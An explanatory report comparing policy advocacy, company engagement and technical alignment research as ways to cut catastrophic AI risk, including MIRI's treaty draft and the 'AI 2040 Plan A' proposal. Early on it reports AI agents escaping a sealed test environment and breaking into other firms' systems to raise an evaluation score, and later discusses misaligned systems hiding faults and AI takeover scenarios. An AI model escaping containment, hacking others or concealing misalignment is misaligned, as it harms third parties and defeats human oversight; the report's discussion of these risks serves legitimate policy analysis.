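# Policy advocacy, engagement with AI companies, and technical alignment research as ways to reduce catastrophic AI risk

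## The three strategies and how to tell them apart

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. People who work to lower it mostly press governments for rules, try to change what the leading AI companies do, or research how to make AI systems do what people intend.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as a novice getting help with a biological weapon), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. It counts loss of control as a malfunction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's wording, in which loss of control means that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.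 Misaligned systems make this more likely. In the definition that ASIS International relays, these are systems whose goals conflict with what developers, users or society at large intend.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of the sealed-off system in which the company was testing them. Once online, they broke into the systems of other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did it to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This is a small-scale precedent for agents using illegal means to reach a goal people set. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains the general worry to newcomers, which is that far more capable agents will do the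 same after people have handed them far more decisions.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, thinks today's models pose little risk but fears their successors. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade is above 10%, and he admits that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In May 2023, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside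 pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

The wider field is more divided than those names suggest. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading venues how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. A quarter said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. The essayist Hanania concluded from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field agrees on nothing.

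Headline probabilities also depend heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, but an event could qualify with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found the least concern among the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts. That could mean that exposure persuades people, or equally that people who find the idea silly don't read up on it. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes doubters with other objections: accelerationists,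 who think restrictions would slow innovation or let China overtake the United States, and AI ethicists, some of whom regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction from current bias, surveillance and exploitation.

Building the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which few companies can pay for. Those that can are called frontier AI companies, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts over three rounds. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, including governments and regulators. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 (a policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards), and found that most risk management remained voluntary.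 Competition makes voluntary commitments harder to keep, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, calls this a collective action problem and concludes that only coordination across all the relevant companies and governments can halt the race.

### What each strategy changes

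Policy advocacy tries to get governments to adopt, keep or enforce rules and agreements on AI. It includes lobbying, campaigning and efforts to influence law through public opinion. It typically concerns laws such as California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require frontier companies to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents to the state.

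Each strategy has a theory of change, the chain of steps by which it should lower the risk. In rough outline, policy advocates must find out who decides and whom those people listen to, then bring a specific proposal. The legislature must pass it in a form strong enough to matter, an agency must enforce it, and companies must change something that bears on the danger, without development simply moving somewhere the rule can't reach. The strategy fails if any step fails, and the early steps often do. *AI safety advocacy*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, warns that there are sometimes a dozen opportunities to kill a bill.

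Engagement changes a company's own decisions. It can come from inside, through employment, advice or a board seat, or from outside, through evaluation, letters, criticism or protest. It first requires leverage, which employees get from having scarce skills and outsiders get from bad publicity. The company then makes a decision it otherwise wouldn't have, such as delaying a release or giving safety teams more computing power. That decision also has to last, which is the step most worth checking. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that, according to 80,000 Hours, halted the company's use of AI for military targeting, but Google has since announced full cooperation with the US government on "all lawful purposes".

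Corporate campaigns and legislative work need to be separated when comparing strategies, because a law applies even to companies that never agreed to it, while a company's decision binds only that company, which can reverse it. 80,000 Hours groups the two under "advocacy", which makes sense as a guide to the skills involved.

Technical alignment research changes what is known about making AI safe. It studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for technical safety research in general, has one chapter on assessing risk, including the risk of loss of control, and another on specifying, building and verifying trustworthy systems. Alignment research draws on both. To reduce catastrophic risk, it must first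 produce a method that works on the models researchers can test. The method must then keep working on much more capable models, take little enough time and money for a company in a hurry to adopt, and be ready before the systems that need it. Finally, someone has to use the method, and researchers usually can't control whether that happens.

### Three conditions

Three conditions would together avert a catastrophe from misaligned AI: a workable method for making powerful systems safe exists in time (method), the companies that matter use it (adoption), and nobody else builds dangerous systems without it (no holdouts).

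| | Method | Adoption | No holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy advocacy | Indirect: wins public money for research, or slows development so that research has longer | Strong: can make use compulsory | Main lever: licences, bans, treaties |
| Engagement | Indirect: wins staff, computing power and model access for researchers | Main lever | Weak: reaches only companies that listen |
| Technical alignment research | Main lever | Indirect: a cheap method meets less resistance | Weak: a published method is open to all, but compels nobody |

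All three conditions must hold, so the chance of success can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. If there is only a one-in-five chance of keeping out holdouts, even the best imaginable alignment research leaves this route to safety with at most a one-in-five chance of working. People who disagree about which strategy to back often do so because they disagree about which condition is least likely to hold.

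The scheme leaves out misuse, since a system that does exactly what its user intends could help a user who wants to cause a pandemic. The three conditions are also only one way to avoid catastrophe. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want no one to build dangerous systems at all, which would prevent the catastrophe whether or not a method exists. Alignment might also turn out to be easy, in which case developers could find and adopt a method without special effort, and the remaining risk would come from the occasional reckless developer.

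The conditions can also conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) gives the example of a campaign to shame AI companies. Shame works best on the companies most responsive to it, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful rivals would take the lead. The essay compares OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 with Facebook reaching it in 2044. The four extra years would help with method, but the change of leader would hurt adoption. The essay acknowledges that these dates are invented, and with a gap of thirty years the delay might be well worth the worse leader. So the disagreement is partly about how much delay a campaign would cause and which companies would fall behind.

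### The inside game and the outside game

A second distinction, between the inside game and the outside game, applies across the three strategies. The inside game means seeking influence through trust and access, while the outside game relies on public and political pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* traces how AI safety advocates worked mostly behind the scenes, in company research teams, government posts and think tanks, until some turned to protests and hunger strikes in the past few years.

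Policy advocacy includes both an inside and an outside game. A lawyer who negotiates amendments with a senator's staff plays the inside game. In 2025 child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, largely by mobilising opposition from outside. Engagement with AI companies also includes both games. Safety researchers have argued within their companies for more computing power for alignment work. From outside, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an index that scores the companies' safety practices, and a campaign called QuitGPT organises consumer boycotts. Technical research fits the distinction less well, because the validity of a proof or an experiment doesn't depend on where someone did it. But where researchers work affects which models they can study and who hears about the results.

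Supporters of each game criticise the other. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, an advocacy group, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative, and that some people in AI safety still sort companies into good guys and bad guys. The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to confuse the policy debate with bad proposals and to damage the reputations of serious organisations by associating them with cranks. It is unclear whether the two games help or hinder each other overall.

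### Borderline cases

Real jobs don't fit these definitions neatly. One way to classify a piece of work is to imagine that it succeeds and ask whether it would change a rule, a company's decision, or the state of knowledge. The test works better for activities than for people.

An alignment researcher at Anthropic, such as Hubinger, can pursue more than one of these strategies. His experiments are technical alignment research, as they would be at a university. If he persuades management to hold back a model, that is engagement by the inside game. When he tells the public that AI could kill everyone, he adds to outside pressure, and whether this counts as policy advocacy or engagement depends on whom he hopes to influence. Anthropic pays him one salary for all of this, and may gain some credibility or capability from employing him. Insiders weigh this differently. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí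 lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on filmed interviews with twelve current and former AI company staff, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as saying he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight; in the terms used here, he doubted that anything he could do inside one company would substitute for regulation.

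Independent evaluators working inside a company are harder to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent third parties to take part in evaluating models, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* piece. At OpenAI's invitation, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had already investigated the July break-in. Evaluators run technical tests, and designing better tests is research. But their work inside the company counts as engagement, because its immediate aim is to change what the company does and the company can withdraw the invitation. If a statute required the company to give them access, they would be helping to enforce a rule, and their work would count as policy.

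Research on verifying a treaty is policy work that uses technical methods. Engineers might study how to detect a large undeclared training run in a data centre, which takes skills that overlap with those of alignment researchers. Success would make an international agreement enforceable, and therefore easier for a suspicious government to sign, which serves the no-holdouts condition. It would not make any AI system behave as intended. A count of the people working on each strategy therefore depends on whether verification engineers are grouped by skill, with alignment researchers, or by purpose, with lobbyists.

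In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. In the text reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. As The Decoder points out, they do not call for a pause. Although the signatories work inside companies, the letter is policy advocacy because they want to change what the government does. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

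Two letters aimed at employers are examples of engagement. The Hill covered one from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes another, in which staff urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. Both have the same format and kind of signatory as the pacing letter and differ only in the intended decision-maker. A letter to government may also affect companies, because an executive who signs it has gone on record.

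### Which strategy matters most, and where the next person should go

The counterfactual impact of an activity is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Its marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or person added, given what others are already doing. The two can differ greatly.

Suppose a bill would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point if it passed. With no campaign, it has a 10% chance of passing. Twenty advocates raise that to 50%, so the expected counterfactual impact of their campaign is 40% of one point, or 0.4 points. A twenty-first advocate would raise the chance from 50% to 51%, which adds 0.01 points. Suppose also that two researchers working on an alignment method together lower the risk by 0.1 points, and a third would add 0.03. The campaign as a whole then reduces risk four times as much as the research does,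 even though one more person would reduce it three times as much by joining the researchers.

The strategy that matters most may not be the one the next person should join. A strategy's importance depends on its whole contribution, while the value of adding one person depends on how crowded the strategy already is, who the person is, and who would otherwise have filled the post. A former Senate aide and a machine learning engineer, for example, would not add the same amount to the same team. If someone takes a safety job that a nearly equal candidate wanted, their counterfactual impact is the difference between what the two would achieve in it, plus the value of the other candidate's move elsewhere.

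Claims of credit also need care. If a bill passes by one vote and three organisations each delivered a vote, each can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without its work. Adding up their counterfactual impacts would give three bills, though only one passed. 80,000 Hours notes that several groups often claim partial credit for the same outcome and that advocates struggle to tell whether they made the difference. It also cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. Someone could share that opinion about where to add people and still believe that alignment research matters more overall.

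## The argument that government action should come first

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that persuading governments deserves more effort than alignment research, although alignment research is the more direct attack on the problem. Their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers will probably not learn to align much more capable systems before companies build them.
2. Competition stops companies from slowing down alone.
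3. Only states can bind every developer.
4. Advocates can move states soon enough.
5. The resulting controls would do less harm than the risk they remove.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. The argument could still guide someone deciding where to work, because policy only needs to be a better option than the alternatives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had spent most of its history on alignment, used this reasoning to defend its own move into policy. MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy update that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of looked worse.

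### Whether alignment research will finish in time

MIRI had changed its mind before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research push. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the push had "largely failed".

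In its 2024 update, MIRI kept some research going but expected to rank policy and communications above it. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and its communications work was meant to support that goal. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

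MIRI gave two main reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. It had also become more optimistic about persuasion. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read piece for a week. At a US Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. By the end of 2024, MIRI was describing alignment research, both its own and the field's, as far too slow to prevent disaster. It didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund the new work.

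Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI's advantage in the medium to long term was in research, and she expected that over the following one to three years, influencing decision-makers at the companies would achieve more than regulation.

MIRI's experience is good evidence that its own programmes stalled, but weaker evidence about other programmes. A commenter on the update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea, and a field using the wrong concepts can look hopeless until shortly before a breakthrough. A defender of MIRI's position replied that he was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but that he would be much less keen on government intervention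 without it.

A more recent objection is that AI systems could quickly do the alignment research themselves. MIRI's technical governance team responds in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the first systems able to help may not be able to solve such hard problems quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. In either case, someone has to be confident that the systems are trustworthy, or at least that they do useful work under safeguards. The team grants that a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed but calls the attempt an irresponsible gamble.

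Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is more hopeful that AI can help with alignment research and almost as pessimistic about timelines. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, while a vast workforce of trustworthy human-level AIs might do it in a few years. He argues that a few months would not be enough, because a clever misaligned system may hide its faults until it no longer has to, so developers can't just test it, patch it and carry on. He thinks the first premise is true of the present race but would probably stop being true if the race slowed down.

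### Why companies can't do it alone, and why states might

Executives who believe the danger is real could stop developing AI, but they don't. As an example of why, MIRI's team cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the AI race because it would happen without him.

Companies do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did when it chose not to release its Mythos model to the public. But a company that withholds a model can still train the next one, and it is training that uses up the time alignment researchers need. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, Kokotajlo says he was encouraged when OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the July 2026 employees' letter on pacing AI development. Their endorsement supports the second premise, since the letter asks governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible. It also required little of them, because they could endorse a slowdown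 for everybody without starting one.

A national law can bind unwilling companies, but only those within that government's reach. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the team estimates that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. If these estimates are right, the third premise holds only for states acting together.

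Kokotajlo thinks national action would achieve more than that, though nobody has tested either estimate. He believes Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He told Lawfare that he possibly regrets writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until the two countries reach a deal, and that he now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it.

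Rules that bind everyone are conceivable because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories can make.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's team published a draft proposal in November 2025 and a revised version in 2026. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. They would get other countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, by imposing sanctions.

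The coalition would first limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. According to the 2026 version of the agreement, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

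To enforce the limits, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections, while inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors at these facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would remain legal, or training new ones.

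The coalition would also restrict research, which the drafters expect to be the most controversial part. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years from now a 10^24 run would achieve what takes about 243 times as much computation today, so a limit on computation alone would become less effective every year. The draft would therefore stop work on more efficient general-purpose algorithms but exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The drafters think this is manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

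The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and members could escalate to "other means" of disrupting a project. The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, wide agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and a single globally monitored project to proceed with.

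### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project published its alternative in July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. (Greenblatt has also used the labels Plan A to Plan D for a different scheme.) The six wrote it as a year-by-year story in which the US government takes their advice and everyone else behaves as the six think realistic. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without government action, it would have come in 2030.

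Kokotajlo sums the plan up in four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid the rapid self-acceleration that would follow if AIs took over AI research.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that nobody gains an overwhelming lead.
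- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the computing power built under it can be destroyed.

The last principle deals with the chips that would pile up during the slowdown created by the other principles. A race that restarted after a breakdown might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Proposed safeguards include kill switches that the rival government controls, or building new data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

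Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the plan's text, explains the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts and keep them in heavily guarded data centres, where other AIs watch them. These AIs then work on alignment. Around 2040, if everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them a veto over actions such as launching nuclear weapons, and the move to superintelligence follows. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause continues.

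### How long to wait, and what to do meanwhile

MIRI's team wants to stop AI development before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, while Plan A proposes building such AI slowly and using it.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer than a decade or two. Arms-control agreements fall apart, as he illustrates with New START, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which by his account barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might develop dangerous AI after a bit more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually allow a university to carry out dangerous training runs. Every year without advanced AI is also another year in which nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen.

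MIRI's team replies that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can always shorten. The team accepts that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. It also points out that researchers can't fully test an alignment method in advance, because they must develop it on systems too weak to take over and then rely on it for systems strong enough to do so.

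According to the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think that in the meantime humanity should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. When a critic raised this under the AI Futures Project announcement, the reply was that a large gain across the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that cleverer people might simply build superintelligence faster, since many of the people racing to build it now are already very clever.

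The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises in which the US and China start out willing to try Plan A. On average, these went better than games that start from a race. Kokotajlo recalls that roughly two of them went wrong in a way relevant to this disagreement. In one, governments severely restricted computing power but had no insight into the research. Alignment made little progress over several years, then a new administration lifted the restrictions and misaligned AIs took over. This suggests that halting is risky without a way to use the time, though ten games run by the group that wrote the plan are weak evidence.

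The choice between Plan A and MIRI's proposal depends largely on which failure seems more likely. If human-level AIs can't be controlled, Plan A would expose people to them for years. Kokotajlo himself gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. If treaties rarely last, MIRI's proposal may not get the decades it needs. Kokotajlo says he might switch to a complete shutdown if that proved more feasible and more stable.

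To get around the second problem, one commenter proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that equip them. Restarting the race would then take 10 to 20 years, long enough to repair a broken treaty. One of Plan A's defenders conceded that this might be as good or better, but worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more if the rest had been scrapped.

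### Cheating and China

Alexander argues that China would agree because it shares the worry about moving too fast and is behind in AI, so it would benefit from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level. The United States has more to give up, and MIRI's team lists the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of its treaty.

80,000 Hours estimates that around 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that are hard to hide, which would help expose cheating. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Under Plan A, a secret project would also have to get ahead of open projects that have nearly all the chips and can speed up if they suspect a rival. MIRI's halt lacks this protection because there would be no open projects.

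These answers mostly address whether cheating would work. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that the incentive to cheat would remain. Two governments that fear AI will agree on a lower ceiling, but each still gains an advantage by slightly exceeding it. Another participant replied that countries do sometimes keep commitments when they would benefit from breaking them. He also put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%, which leaves a substantial chance of missing one. Someone must also decide whether an odd reading from a data centre is an accounting error or a sign of a weapons programme, and a president who wants the deal to survive has a reason to call it an error.

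### Whether governments will act soon enough

Supporters defend the fourth premise least confidently. MIRI's team says outright that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist. Plan A gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the obstacles to the plan, including a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" when it describes world leaders setting politics aside.

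Alarming a government might also produce the wrong policy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement commented that politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that a president who decided AI companies had become too powerful might just take them over. Advocates would then have convinced the government of the danger but got nationalisation instead of a treaty.

Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington know what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. Alexander borrows Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Jess Whittlestone's November 2025 article *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* offers more practical advice for the time before the crisis. Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience,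 wrote it after US vice president JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety.

Whittlestone describes three paths for advocates. They can try to raise political interest with better arguments, aimed at decision-makers or the public. They can work with the current level of interest and propose measures that reduce AI risk while serving something governments already want. Or they can prepare detailed policies now for when an incident brings attention back. She would like the field to pursue all three at once. She insists that the overlap with other goals be genuine, because promoting safety measures under false pretences would damage the integrity of the work.

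This is a good answer to the charge that advocacy is pointless while governments ignore the issue, but it doesn't show that they will take notice in time. Even a small chance of success can justify the work, as a rough calculation shows. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race, which puts the risk at 50% or more. If the risk is 50% and Plan A would reduce it to his estimate of 15%, advocates who raised the plan's chance of adoption by one percentage point would lower the total risk by 0.35 points. The result depends on his risk estimates and on whether advocates can raise the odds by a point, which is very hard to know.

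### The moderate version

Many advocates ask for much less than a halt. They want companies to publish their safety practices, let outsiders audit them and report serious incidents, which is roughly what the state laws described earlier cover. Whittlestone's second path leads to similar measures. A government that cares mainly about innovation or national security still has reasons to build its own ability to monitor AI, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, and to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

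Someone can support these measures without believing that alignment is out of reach or that China will sign an agreement. They are also easier to pass and do less harm if they prove unnecessary. But they don't stop the AI race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that transparency laws and similar reforms are good but don't seriously change the picture. His own list of next steps for the United States includes whistleblower protection, chip tracking, and a stronger measure that would require companies to spend, say, 80% of their computing power on serving customers and only 20% on research and development.

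MIRI's team would also begin with transparency and confidence-building and work up to the full treaty, as arms-control agreements have tended to do. On that view, the moderate measures are the first stage of the ambitious ones. But the process could stop there, and the team warns that more chips spread around the world with every year of delay, making later monitoring harder.

Moderate rules have an advantage when nobody yet knows what to require. Thiergart thought that working out how to regulate using scientific measurements should be a priority for at least a year or two. Disclosure and incident reports would help supply that knowledge, while a rule that prescribes particular tests could write the wrong ones into law. MIRI's team admits that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, so it sets the limit low and lets the parties change it. This makes sense for starting a halt,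 since a regulator can stop every large run without knowing which are safe. Ending the halt is harder, and the 2024 update concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume.

Plan A demands more of its regulators, because they must judge new research as it appears. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper about a training dataset, and academics starting to suspect that the company's model has become smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time anyone acts, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The critic doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and trusted governments more with regulating factories and chips, because they are physical objects. Plan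 A can't rely on transparency instead. According to a podcast host who interviewed him, Romeo Dean accepted that the slowdown in algorithms has to come mainly from regulation.

### What the controls would cost

Several readers of Plan A called its chip rules Orwellian, and Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) by listing what they require. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be secure against attack, and their chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them. Anyone training AI would have to publish basic facts about it and be able to prove what code they were running.

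Alexander compares this with American controls on drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record sales in a database. Doctors and patients find the system infuriating, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and the country hasn't become a police state. He expects the chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent. The rules would exempt laptops and phones, because training one frontier model on them would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's supply, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. If production of consumer devices nearly doubled, governments might have to cap it or require chips that can't train AI. He also admits one real loss of freedom, a ban from 2030 on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

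The comparison fits the paperwork well, but is weaker for a switch that lets a foreign government turn off a country's data centres. It hardly fits MIRI's draft, in which officials question scientists about their research. For that questioning, MIRI's team points to the secrecy rules around nuclear research.

The drafters accept that governments could abuse such powers, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Kokotajlo makes a similar case for Plan A. When his interviewer suggested that a would-be dictator could exploit it, he called the idea "totally false". He argued that a slow pace keeps rivals close to one another and that published training methods make it hard to build secret loyalties into a model. He allowed that a complete shutdown might do even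 more to prevent a concentration of power. In one of his group's exercises, though, the AIs were aligned and the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Slowing AI development would also delay some of its benefits. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in their scenario the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown while diseases get cured. Those figures come from the group's own model of AIs that don't exist yet. MIRI's draft would delay more of the benefits. People could keep using existing systems and narrow tools, but general-purpose AI would stay roughly where it was for as long as the halt lasted, and any cure that needed something better would have to wait.

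MIRI's team thinks a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a treaty, since regulators in the nuclear industry guard against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. But a treaty's benefit is only the part of that risk it removes. A treaty with a one-in-three chance of holding long enough would remove at most about three of those ten percentage points, while people would bear its burdens from the day it took effect. Removing three points of extinction risk would still justify enormous sacrifices, but someone who puts the risk near zero, as Yann LeCun does, would expect almost no benefit in return.

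## What policy advocacy has achieved

Policy advocacy can lead to four successive results: officials and voters begin to take the risk seriously (attention), a legislature or government adopts a binding rule (law passed), an agency applies the rule to companies (law enforced), and companies then do something that makes a catastrophe less likely (risk reduced). A campaign can get a whole country talking about a risk without getting a law passed, or help pass a law that changes nothing a company does. Most claims of success are about attention and new laws, because these are much easier to count than enforcement or reduced risk.

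Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. Companies never had to comply with the law that advocates had originally won, because it was not due to take effect until 30 June (Clubic, *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États*, 2026).

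### Laws and institutions

| Measure | What happened | Furthest step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | Signed October 2023, rescinded by Trump January 2025 | Binding rule, since undone |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Attention |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Law passed |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Law passed |
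| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with annual audits | Law passed |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with powers to fine since August 2026 | Enforcement possible |
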